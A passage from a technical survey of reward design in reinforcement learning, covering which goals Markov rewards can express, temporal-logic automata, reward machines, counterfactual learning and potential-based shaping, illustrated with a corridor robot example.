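David Abel, Will Dabney and colleagues studied the problem more generally in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They let a designer state a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. The rankings may leave some pairs unranked, and all the policies are deterministic and memoryless. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same value and every other policy has a lower one. It expresses a ranking if the values of the policies, or the returns of the trajectories, follow that ranking. Each of the three kinds includes tasks that no reward expresses.

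The simplest example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. To see the difficulty, suppose that either action moves the agent to the other state. Let $V_{ij}$ be the value of taking action $i$ in the first state and action $j$ in the second. The agent alternates between the states, so

$$V_{ij} = \frac{R(s_1,a_i) + \gamma R(s_2,a_j)}{1-\gamma^2}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad V_{12}+V_{21} = V_{11}+V_{22}.$$

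The task requires $V_{12}$ and $V_{21}$ both to exceed $V_{11}$ and $V_{22}$, which would make the left side larger than the right. The correct choice in one state depends on the choice in the other, and a sum of separate rewards has no term for that dependence. According to Abel and colleagues, changing the transitions or the discount does not help.

They also consider a looser criterion, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. The example above still cannot be expressed, but a similar one can. Suppose the task forbids only the policy that uses the second action in both states. If the three acceptable policies must have equal values, the equation forces $V_{22}$ to equal them too. If their values can differ, the designer can give the second action a lower reward than the first in each state, which makes $V_{22}$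 the lowest value.

When a suitable reward exists, an algorithm can find it. A policy's value is, as in the last section, a weighted sum of the rewards, with the discounted frequencies of its actions as the weights. "This policy beats that one" is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can solve a list of these. For a set of acceptable policies the steps are:

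1. List the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. Compute the weights for every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Look for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same value and every fringe policy a value lower by at least $\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ as large as possible.
4. If $\epsilon$ is positive, return the rewards. Otherwise, no reward expresses the task.

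The algorithm can ignore all other unacceptable policies. Improving any policy one state at a time leads to an optimal policy. A series of improvements that starts outside the acceptable set has to pass through a fringe policy to enter it, so the starting policy is no better than that fringe policy.

The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the length of the list of policies, but the list can be very long. Even the seven-cell corridor has $3^7 = 2{,}187$ deterministic memoryless policies. The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities. The designer cannot avoid this requirement by finding a reward for each of a few likely environments and combining them, because some tasks can be expressed by a reward in each of two environments but not by the same reward in both.

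Abel and colleagues also ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, using 200 sets per setting. In nearly all settings, some sets were inexpressible, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not rare, but the experiment is weaker evidence of how often they occur in practice, since people's goals are not random sets of policies.

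### Several objectives, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate set a stricter standard, requiring a reward to rank all policies as the designer would. They argue that training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect ones matters. The driving rewards that rank crashing above staying parked illustrate this. But even when no reward for a task meets this standard, a reward may still exist whose best policy is the one the designer wants, so their negative results don't rule out every useful reward.

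Consider a designer with several rewards, such as one for safety and one for speed, whose values are $J_1, \dots, J_k$. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward on the same states can reproduce the designer's ranking only if the ranking follows a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = w_1 J_1(\pi) + \dots + w_k J_k(\pi).$$

Apart from trivial cases, a reward on the current state cannot express strict priorities, where speed only breaks ties in safety. Nor can it express judging a policy by its worst score or by the number of targets it meets. It also cannot express maximising one score while keeping another above a minimum, which is a natural way to ask for fast driving with a limit on crashes. A large weight on safety can approximate a strict priority, but the designer needs to know how high the scores can go to choose that weight.

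Their second result concerns risk. Someone might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists describe such caution by applying a concave function $U$, one that flattens out as returns grow, to the return $G$ and averaging $U(G)$ instead of $G$. When the discount is at least 0.5, no second step reward can have $U(G)$ as its return. Any two rewards that rank all sequences of states and actions in the same order then have returns satisfying $G_1 = bG_2 + a$ with $b > 0$, so the second reward can only rescale the first and can't add caution.

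This result covers all conceivable sequences, including ones the environment makes impossible. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, a step reward can produce any $U(G)$ because the state already contains the history.

The third class, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, concerns what the agent could do. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent never has to go back, so a record of its actions does not show whether it obeyed. In a known environment, the designer can list the states with no way back and penalise them. No single reward does this for every environment, and making the list requires knowledge of the environment that a learning agent lacks. Skalse and Abate suggest that the agent learn a separate estimate of how well it could return from each state and use that estimate in its reward, but they did not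 test this.

### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

These examples look like a refutation of the reward hypothesis from the first section. Bowling and colleagues reply that it depends on what counts as a goal. The conditions they place on preferences between gambles over histories are five axioms:

- **Completeness.** For any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
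- **Independence.** Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a fixed factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that the first four guarantee a score $u$ for histories whose average ranks all gambles correctly. The recipe in the first section turns this score into rewards that may depend on the entire history. The fifth axiom removes that dependence. Bowling and colleagues prove that all five hold exactly when there are a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$, both functions of a single step, with

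$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with the step $t$ in front. The discount may vary from step to step, which gives the designer more freedom than the fixed discount of most learning algorithms.

The corridor task breaks the fifth axiom. Walking from cell 1 to B and waiting in cell 1 both have value 0, because neither history includes a visit to A. If the step from A to cell 1 is added to the start of each, the first becomes a success and the second remains a failure. The difference in value is now 1, and no factor can turn a difference of 0 into 1. If the state also records that the robot has been to A, the difference is 1 from the beginning, and this comparison no longer breaks the axiom. The two-state task of Abel and colleagues breaks the same axiom.

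A limit on crashes violates a different axiom, independence. Suppose a car should arrive on time as often as possible while crashing on at most 1% of trips. The fast route gets it there on time on 98% of trips and ends in a crash on 2%. The slow route gets it there on time on 90% of trips and never ends in a crash. Only the slow route meets the limit, so it is better. Now suppose a fair coin flip before each trip determines whether the car drives or stays at home. With the fast route, the car now arrives on time 49% of the time and crashes 1% of the time, which is within the limit. With the slow route, it arrives on time 45% of the time. The fast route is now better, and this reversal violates independence because the same coin flip was added to both options.

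This counts against the hypothesis only if the preference is reasonable. A defender can say that a crash is just as bad when a coin was involved, so the designer should set a fixed penalty for crashes and let the car trade them off. But a regulator who sets a maximum accident rate for a fleet has a recognisable purpose and no obvious duty to set such a penalty. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly argues that anyone who accepts the hypothesis gives up goals that are incomparable or that have no common measure. Bowling and colleagues have proved which preferences rewards can represent, but a proof can't show that people should have only those.

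### Which goals memory can repair

Adding memory to the state helps whenever each complete run can be scored on its own and a policy's value is the average of those scores. The state can then record whatever the score depends on, and the method from the first section gives the step rewards. The probability of satisfying a specification is one such objective, since a run scores 1 if it satisfies the specification and 0 if it doesn't. The amount of memory needed is a practical concern, but a small automaton is enough for many specifications, as the next section explains.

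| Goal | What the reward would have to know | Can memory supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Visit A, then B | Whether the robot has been to A | Yes, one bit |
| Use each action in exactly one of two states | The action chosen in the other state | Yes |
| Maximise a cautious utility $U(G)$ | The total reward so far | Yes, but the total may take many values |
| Keep the variance of the return below a limit | The returns of other runs | No |
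| Succeed in at least 90% of runs, otherwise be quick | How often other runs succeed | No |
| Always be able to return to the start | Which states have a way back | No, this takes knowledge of the environment |

For a cautious utility $U$ without discounting, the state stores the running total $g$, and the reward for each step changes from $r$ to $U(g+r) - U(g)$. If $U$ is the square root, the certain 5 is worth 2.24 and the even chance of 11 is worth 1.66 on average, so the agent now takes the safe option.

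Variance is harder because it depends on how far each run's return is from the average over all runs. Suppose one policy always returns 0 and another always returns 10, so both have zero variance. A third policy tosses a coin at the start and follows one or the other, which gives a variance of 25. If the variance can be at most 1, the first two policies are acceptable and the third is not. But however we score individual runs, the third policy's average score is halfway between those of the other two, so it can't rank below both. This is true no matter how much the agent remembers.

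In an apparent counterexample from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. Its objective is the average total minus a penalty on the variance. With even odds, always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. The second policy is better if the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance. It requires the agent to remember the first reward, and once the state includes that reward, a step reward can make the policy optimal. But the designer has to know to aim for a total of 1, and the right target depends on the odds and the penalty. Although adding memory solves this particular case, variance is still not a property of single runs.

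Success rates raise a similar difficulty. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) considers a designer who wants a certain trajectory to occur with a probability of at least 0.5 and doesn't care about any excess. Any scoring of single trajectories that makes 0.5 better than 0.3 also makes 0.9 better than 0.5, so it can't express this indifference. This does little harm if the threshold is the whole goal, because maximising the probability will meet the threshold whenever that is possible. It matters when the designer would rather give up the excess probability for something else, such as speed.

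The same work compares 17 ways of stating objectives by the rankings of memoryless policies that each can express. Linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", gives each run only a 1 or a 0, so in a deterministic environment it cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies, whereas ordinary step rewards can. But it can express some rankings over endless runs that neither step rewards nor reward machines (finite-state machines that output rewards) can express. The most expressive options can state almost anything, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no current method can optimise them in general.

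When adding memory doesn't make a goal expressible, a designer can use several rewards and an algorithm built for them. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards together can always pick out a given set of deterministic policies. In the two-state example, one reward can equal 1 each time the agent takes the first action, and another can do the same for the second. Requiring a value of at least $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$ on both rewards selects the two policies that use each action once and excludes the two that repeat an action. Specialised algorithms also exist for strict priorities, limits on cost and some measures of risk, so an agent may still be able to learn a goal that no single reward can express.

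## Turning the goal into an automaton and rewarding acceptance

In the corridor, the robot's state must also include whether it has been to A. A designer could add this by hand, but it is easy to miss something when the goal is longer. The method in this section uses a formula for the goal to determine what the state must include. Software converts the formula into a small finite-state machine, adds the machine's state to the environment's, and gives a fixed reward when the machine first reaches an accepting state.

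### Writing the goal in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". Computer scientists first used it to specify concurrent programs, on runs that never end. Episodes do end, so the usual choice here is the finite-trace version, LTLf. A trace is the sequence of label sets that the labelling function produces along a trajectory. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define when a formula holds at step $i$ of a trace, written $\tau, i \models \varphi$. A basic fact such as A holds at step $i$ if it is in $L(s_i)$. The main operator is "until":

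$$\tau,i \models \varphi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi_2 \iff \tau,j\models\varphi_2 \text{ for some } j \ge i, \text{ and } \tau,k\models\varphi_1 \text{ for all } i\le k<j .$$

The formula $\varphi_1\;\mathsf{U}\;\varphi_2$ requires $\varphi_2$ to become true before the trace ends and $\varphi_1$ to hold at every step before that. "Eventually" is a special case, $\mathsf{F}\varphi = \text{true}\;\mathsf{U}\;\varphi$, and "always" means that $\varphi$ is never false, $\mathsf{G}\varphi = \neg\mathsf{F}\neg\varphi$.

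The corridor goal is $\mathsf{F}(A \wedge \mathsf{F}B)$, which means the robot must eventually visit A and later visit B. If it also had to stay out of a cell C until it finished, the formula would be $\neg C\;\mathsf{U}\;(A \wedge (\neg C\;\mathsf{U}\;B))$.

Some familiar formulas change their meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}A$ means that the robot keeps returning to A, but on a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it only means that the robot is in A on the last step, because that step comes at or after every other step. If a designer specifies a patrol this way, the robot can stay away from A until the episode is nearly over.

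### From the formula to an automaton

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states $Q$, a starting state $q_0$, some accepting states, and a transition function $\delta(q, \ell)$ that gives the next state when the automaton reads the label set $\ell$ in state $q$. The automaton accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state after reading the whole trace. Every LTLf formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo and Vardi, gives an algorithm for building this automaton.

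The algorithm splits a formula into what must hold now and what remains for later. For example, $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ holds if $\varphi$ holds now or if $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ holds from the next step. After a step outside A, the whole corridor formula remains. After a step in A there are two ways to go on: look for B, or keep looking for a later visit to A. A machine with such choices is nondeterministic. A standard technique, the subset construction, removes the choices by following all of them at once. Once the software has merged states that make no difference to acceptance, the corridor goal needs three:

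| State | No label | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$: still to visit A | $q_0$ | $q_1$ | $q_0$ |
| $q_1$: still to visit B | $q_1$ | $q_1$ | $q_2$ |
| $q_2$: done (accepting) | $q_2$ | $q_2$ | $q_2$ |

A visit to B before A leaves the automaton in $q_0$, as it should.

### Pairing the automaton with the environment

The product process has a state for every pair $(s,q)$ of an environment state and an automaton state. Its transition probabilities are those of the environment, with the automaton following along:

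$$P_\otimes\big((s,q),a,(s',q')\big) = \begin{cases} P(s,a,s') & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

After each step, the agent reads the labels of the state it has reached and looks up the next automaton state. It doesn't need to know $P$ for this.

The corridor has seven cells and the automaton has three states, which makes 21 pairs of cell and state. The table gives all 63 transitions. Each entry lists the new pairs for moving left, staying put and moving right, and bold marks the transitions that first reach the accepting state.

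| Cell | In $q_0$ | In $q_1$ | In $q_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0q1, 0q1, 1q0 | 0q1, 0q1, 1q1 | 0q2, 0q2, 1q2 |
| 1 | 0q1, 1q0, 2q0 | 0q1, 1q1, 2q1 | 0q2, 1q2, 2q2 |
| 2 | 1q0, 2q0, 3q0 | 1q1, 2q1, 3q1 | 1q2, 2q2, 3q2 |
| 3 | 2q0, 3q0, 4q0 | 2q1, 3q1, 4q1 | 2q2, 3q2, 4q2 |
| 4 | 3q0, 4q0, 5q0 | 3q1, 4q1, 5q1 | 3q2, 4q2, 5q2 |
| 5 | 4q0, 5q0, 6q0 | 4q1, 5q1, **6q2** | 4q2, 5q2, 6q2 |
| 6 | 5q0, 6q0, 6q0 | 5q1, **6q2**, **6q2** | 5q2, 6q2, 6q2 |

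The robot starts in 3q0. Two of the pairs, 0q0 and 6q1, never occur, because arriving in the cell moves the automaton on.

Cell 3 is now three different states, so a memoryless policy on the pairs can go left from 3q0 and right from 3q1. The best policy is to go left in $q_0$ and right in $q_1$, and it needs no clock. It also works when moves are unreliable. If each move fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the robot where it was, the robot needs at least nine successful moves out of twelve, and it gets them in about 97.4% of episodes.

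### The acceptance reward and why it works

The reward is a fixed amount $c$ for entering an accepting state from a non-accepting one:

$$R\big((s,q),(s',q')\big) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } q' \text{ is accepting and } q \text{ is not},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that if one policy has a higher value than another under this reward, it also has a higher satisfaction probability. They assume that the automaton is "terminally accepting", meaning that it can never leave the accepting states once it has entered them. The proof is short:

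1. A run that satisfies the specification enters the accepting states once and stays there, so its return is exactly $c$.
2. A run that violates the specification never enters them, so its return is 0.
3. Therefore $G(\tau) = c \cdot \mathbf{1}(\tau \models \varphi)$ for every run, and averaging over the runs of a policy gives

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[G(\tau)] = c \cdot \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\tau \models \varphi).$$

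*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, states explicitly that terminal acceptance determines whether a run has return $c$ or 0.

This result is stronger than the optimality-preserving condition of Alur and colleagues because the reward ranks every pair of policies correctly, including pairs of bad policies. The reward and the goal are therefore an unhackable pair in the sense of Skalse and colleagues.

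When these conditions fail, the reward can favor the wrong behavior. Suppose the goal is to be in A when the episode ends. The automaton accepts only while the robot is in A. A robot that steps in and out of A collects $c$ on steps 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, while one that goes to A and stays there collects it once. The first robot can also step out of A on the last step, failing the task, without losing any reward.

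The same problem affects any rule that has to hold for the whole episode. The warehouse robot from the first section could deliver its parcel, collect the reward and then drive into the loading lane. The designer can end the episode at the delivery, so that the robot can't break the rule afterwards, or give the reward $c$ on the last step if the automaton is then in an accepting state. The second option requires the state to include a clock.

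The theorem also assumes episodes of bounded length and no discount. With a discount, a success on step $t$ is worth only $\gamma^{t-1}c$, so the agent may prefer a quick, risky route. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a route that succeeds on step 5 with probability 0.8 is worth $0.52c$, while one that always succeeds on step 10 is worth $0.39c$. Still, in episodes of $N$ steps, the best discounted policy has at least $\gamma^{N-1}$ times the highest possible satisfaction probability. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this factor is about 90% for the corridor but practically zero for an episode of 1,000 steps. The later section "Rewards for tasks that never end" covers runs without a stopping point.

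Finally, the labels have to be correct. The automaton's only input is the labels from the labelling function, so if a faulty sensor reports B in cell 4, the robot earns its reward there.

### Conditions on numbers

An ordinary automaton needs someone to define facts like "at A" beforehand. In a symbolic automaton, which Balakrishnan and colleagues use, each transition has a condition on the environment's variables. For example, if the agent has to reach the region $x \ge 4 \wedge y \ge 4$ on a grid, the automaton leaves its starting state when the agent's coordinates meet this condition. If the agent has to get there within $\tau$ steps, the automaton has one state for each elapsed step, plus an accepting state and a "reject" state for missing the deadline.

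The acceptance reward and its proof are the same as before. The advantage is that the conditions contain distances. An agent at $(3,1)$ is 4 steps along the axes from meeting the condition above, while the label "not at the goal" would be the same at $(3,1)$ and $(0,0)$. Balakrishnan and colleagues use these distances to give extra rewards along the way, which the next section explains.

### Reward machines

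An acceptance automaton gives a verdict on the run, and a separate rule turns the verdict into a reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, combine the two in a finite-state machine that outputs the rewards directly. (They had proposed the idea in 2018.) A reward machine is a tuple

$$\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle,$$

where $U$ is a set of machine states, $u_0$ the starting one, $F$ a set of terminal states that end the episode, and $\delta_u$ a transition function that reads labels. The last component, $\delta_r$, assigns each machine state a whole reward function on the environment's states and actions. In a simple reward machine, $\delta_r$ assigns a number to each transition instead.

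Their running example is an office where the agent should fetch coffee and bring it to a desk without breaking any decorations. The machine moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$ when the agent gets the coffee, and from $u_1$ to a terminal state with a reward of 1 when the agent delivers it. Stepping on a decoration also leads to a terminal state, with a reward of 0. A terminal state may therefore mean failure, so not every terminal state is an accepting state.

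Reward machines can express goals that a yes-or-no automaton can't, such as "as many laps as possible", by giving a reward for every lap. They can also add a penalty on each step for wasted effort. They cannot count without limit, because the number of machine states is fixed. The theorem does not hold for reward machines in general. Any reward on single steps is a reward machine with one state, including the +1 scheme that makes the robot stay in A, so a reward written in this form can still be the wrong one. Researchers have also learned these machines from data, and "Errors in the goal, the labels and the automaton" covers the risks.

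### Learning from one step in every automaton state

The acceptance reward is about as sparse as a reward can be, since only one of the 57 possible transitions from corridor pairs earns it. A robot that moves at random still completes the task only once in 830 episodes, because the automaton helps it remember A but doesn't help it find A.

Sparsity is a serious problem for some tasks and a mild one for others. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured its effect on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate $Q$ of the return for each action in each state. In a 25 × 25 grid where the agent had to visit three far corners in order, Q-learning learned nothing useful from the acceptance reward in 50,000 training rounds. But in a 16 × 16 grid with two alternative routes to the goal, the same reward worked well.

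Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce it by using what the agent already knows about the machine. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$. The environment would have done the same whatever state the machine was in, and the agent can calculate what the machine would have done. It can therefore learn from one experience for every machine state $\bar u$, namely a step from the pair $(s,\bar u)$ to the pair $(s',\bar u')$ with the reward $\bar r$, where

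$$\bar u' = \delta_u(\bar u, L(s')), \qquad \bar r = \delta_r(\bar u)(s,a,s').$$

They call these counterfactual experiences. In the corridor, suppose the robot moves from cell 5 into B before visiting A. The real transition, from 5q0 to 6q0, gives no reward. The counterfactual one, from 5q1 to 6q2, gives a reward of $c$, so the robot learns how to finish the task before it has completed the first part. A robot moving at random enters B in about 30% of episodes, so it sees its first reward after three or four episodes on average, instead of about 830.

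Counterfactual experiences don't distort what the agent learns, because each has the same probability as the real transition it copies. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning (one estimate per pair and action) still converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The method needs an algorithm that can learn from steps its own policy didn't take.

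In their experiments, counterfactual updates beat ordinary learning on the product process every time. The difference was clearest for a simulated running robot that received a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. With counterfactual updates, it completed nine laps per episode by the end of training. Without them, the same learning algorithm did no better than random after 30 million steps.

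The updates helped much less when the robot only had to reach a distant point F, passing four markers on the way. The robot was rewarded only at F, and it was no more likely to get there by accident in one stage than in another. Sharing experience is useful when the agent often does the work of one stage while in another. It also takes more computing time, since every step now leads to one update per machine state.

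Later work has extended the idea. *About Time* deals with deadlines and minimum delays:

- *About Time* (2025) gives the machine clocks and generates counterfactual experiences for other clock readings and waiting times, which raised returns in two small test environments.
- *Do It for HER* (2026) combines the updates with hindsight experience replay, which learns from a failed run by treating what the agent did reach as its goal. An automaton with $|Q|$ states then yields $2|Q|$ artificial runs for each real one.
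- *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) reports that, given the reward machine, its model-based algorithm needed about a hundred times fewer samples than the best published alternatives, and in one case a thousand times fewer. The tests were in versions of the office grid, so they say little about robots with continuous movements.

### One policy for each transition

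Another way to handle sparse rewards is to train a separate policy for each transition of the automaton. The corridor task splits into "reach A" and "get from A to B". If each part has its own 12-step episodes, a random robot completes the first about 30% of the time and the second about 5% of the time, so both are much easier to discover than the full task.

Toro Icarte and colleagues tried a version of this in which a higher-level policy chooses which transition to attempt next. It usually learned faster than counterfactual updates at first but ended up with worse policies, because each low-level policy finishes its own part as quickly as possible and ignores what comes next. In the office, the agent fetches coffee from the nearest machine even if another is closer to the desk. The running robot reached each end of its lap at full speed, overshot, and managed about six laps instead of nine.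 This version was the best method for reaching the distant point F, where running at full speed is close to the best plan.

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, added planning to the idea in an algorithm called DiRL. The designer writes the task in a small language with four constructs: achieve a condition, do so while ensuring another, do one task after another, or do either of two tasks. DiRL turns this into a graph without loops. Its vertices are regions of the environment and its edges are subtasks. Then it proceeds as follows:

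1. Start at the initial vertex and train a policy for each edge that leaves it. The basic reward is an acceptance reward for that edge alone.
2. Estimate by sampling the probability $P(e)$ that each policy completes its edge $e$ safely, and give the edge a cost of $-\log P(e)$.
3. Move on to the unprocessed vertex with the lowest total cost from the start. Train policies for its outgoing edges, starting from the states in which the earlier policies actually arrive.
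4. Stop on reaching a final vertex, and run the policies along the cheapest path one after another.

The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, so that Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, can compare routes. Two subtasks with success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 cost about 0.33 together, and $e^{-0.33}$ is about 0.72, their product. In general, for a path $\rho$ with total cost $c(\rho)$,

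$$\Pr(\tau \models \varphi) \ge e^{-c(\rho)}.$$

This is a lower bound because a run may satisfy the specification in a way other than the planned one. DiRL may still miss the best policy, because each edge policy is as short-sighted as those in the office, and the final policy follows one fixed path even when the best continuation depends on where the agent arrives in a region.

The main test was a set of 16 connected rooms with five tasks of increasing length. DiRL learned all five, while none of the five earlier methods learned any task beyond the second. The number of training steps DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. It also learned to pick up and place a block with a simulated robot arm. These results were impressive for 2021, but DiRL used denser rewards within each subtask and a simulator that could restart from any state the agent had already seen. A physical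 robot can't restart this way, but Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest that it could run its earlier policies to get back to the right region, which would take extra steps.

Two other papers divide the task differently. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the structure of the specification to split the reward and the training schedule but keeps a single policy, so it doesn't switch policies at run time. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) combines behaviours that people have demonstrated separately to follow a temporal-logic instruction given afterwards.

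### How large the automaton can get

All of these methods depend on the automaton being small. An automaton for visiting ten places in a fixed order needs 11 states, but one for visiting them in any order needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, one for each set of places already visited, even though the formula is just as short. The product process is then 1,024 times as large as the environment, and counterfactual learning makes 1,024 updates per step.

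De Giacomo and Vardi explain that, in the worst case, the nondeterministic automaton is exponentially larger than the formula, and making it deterministic adds a second exponential. A formula of length $n$ may then need roughly $2^{2^n}$ states, which is over four billion for $n = 5$. In practice, according to *DeepDFA* (2026), the automaton is often quite small. Merging equivalent states during the construction also helps, and *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) extends that technique to formulas about endless runs.

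The way a designer phrases a goal can greatly affect the size of the automaton. For the goal "be in A on the tenth step from the end", a nondeterministic automaton needs only 11 states because it can guess when the tenth-last step has come. A deterministic one needs 1,024 because it has to keep track of whether the robot was in A on each of the last ten steps. De Giacomo et al. (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, study formulas that look back from the end of the run instead of forward from the start. These can express the same goals and avoid one of the two exponential increases in size, but only if the designer writes the goal that way to begin with, since translating an existing formula also takes a lot of computation.

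DiRL avoids the problem by restricting the language. The number of vertices in its graph is proportional to the length of the specification, but the language has no construct for "do all of these in any order". A designer who wants that has to write out the alternative orders, which makes the specification itself long.

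## Adding step-by-step rewards without changing the best policy

The acceptance reward ranks every policy correctly, but an untrained robot rarely earns it. Smaller rewards along the way would help, although they can go wrong, as with the bicycle that rode in circles. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which extra rewards are safe to add in any environment. Its method, potential-based shaping, works well with an automaton because a program can calculate the extra rewards from the automaton's conditions.

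### Extra rewards that cancel

The designer picks a function $\Phi(s)$, the potential, that is high in promising states and low in unpromising ones. On each step the agent receives the ordinary reward plus the change in potential:

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out what this does to the return of an episode with $N$ steps. The potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. These terms cancel, and what remains is

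$$G'(\tau) = G(\tau) + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ does not depend on the agent's actions. If the term for the last state is zero, shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This is stronger than the optimality-preserving condition of Alur and colleagues. The shaped and original rewards are also an unhackable pair in the sense of Skalse and colleagues.

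In a run that never ends, a discount below 1 shrinks the last term to nothing, provided the potential is bounded. The effect is then easy to see state by state. According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), the best achievable returns with and without shaping satisfy

$$Q'^{*}(s,a) = Q^{*}(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Shaping subtracts the same number from every action in a state, so the best action is still the best.

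A bonus that doesn't cancel out when the robot retraces its steps can make it loop forever. Suppose the corridor robot has no time limit, earns 6 for completing the task, and gets an extra 1 for each step towards its next target, with no penalty for stepping away. At $\gamma = 0.99$, going straight to A and then to B earns about 14. Pacing between cells 3 and 2 earns 1 on every second step, or about 50 in total after discounting, so the best policy never completes the task. Even with a penalty of 1 for each step away, pacing still earns about 0.5, because each penalty comes one step after the matching bonus and is discounted more. The factor $\gamma$ in the shaping formula corrects for this.

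Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state that, without discounting, the extra rewards around any closed loop must add up to zero. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, except rescaling the original, can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer assumes something about the environment. Suppose the bonuses between two states add up to 3 on one route and 2 on another. If the original reward favours the second route by half a point, the bonuses reverse the choice. Bonuses preserve the best policy in every environment only if all routes between the same two states give the same total. Such bonuses always equal the change in some potential.

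### The potential of the last state

When an episode ends, the leftover term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ depends on the state in which it ends. Grześ gives an example in which the agent can finish in a state $g_1$ for a reward of 0 or in $g_2$ for a reward of 100. The potential is 1,000 at $g_1$, 10 at $g_2$ and 0 in the state before them. With shaping, finishing in $g_1$ is worth $1000\gamma$ and finishing in $g_2$ is worth $100 + 10\gamma$, so at any discount factor above about 0.1 the agent prefers $g_1$, even though its original reward is lower.

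His solution is to treat the potential as zero in whatever state a run ends, even if it ends because time is up. A cell in the middle of the corridor keeps its usual potential while the robot passes through it, and counts as zero only if the run ends there. Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the extra reward on the final step, but that doesn't work, because the same imbalance can arise one step earlier. Without a discount, any constant works as well as zero if it is the same for every end state.

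*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that, with this correction, if the only original reward is for reaching a goal, all runs that miss it have the same return. A run that almost succeeds scores no better than one that makes no progress. The extra rewards still guide an algorithm such as Q-learning, which updates its estimates after each step, but they don't help an algorithm that only compares the totals of whole runs. The paper therefore keeps nonzero potentials at the end of a run, giving up the exact guarantee to speed up learning.

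### A potential from the automaton's conditions

Balakrishnan and colleagues derive their symbolic potential, $D$, from the distances in a symbolic automaton's conditions. It estimates how far the agent still has to travel, so it should fall as the agent makes progress. They therefore subtract its change instead of adding it, which corresponds to $\Phi = -D$ in the notation above.

Write $\psi(q,q')$ for the condition on the transition from automaton state $q$ to $q'$. The calculation has three parts:

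1. Measure the distance from the agent's current state $s$ to the nearest point that satisfies the next condition, $\psi(q,q')$.
2. Add the distances between the regions for the later conditions, up to an accepting state. Call this sum $W(q,q')$. It is zero if $q'$ is already accepting.
3. Do this for each useful transition out of $q$ and take the smallest total.

In symbols, outside the accepting states,

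$$D(s,q) = \min_{q'}\big[\operatorname{dist}(s,\psi(q,q')) + W(q,q')\big],$$

$$W(q,q') = \min_{q''\neq q'}\big[d_H(\psi(q,q'),\psi(q',q'')) + W(q',q'')\big].$$

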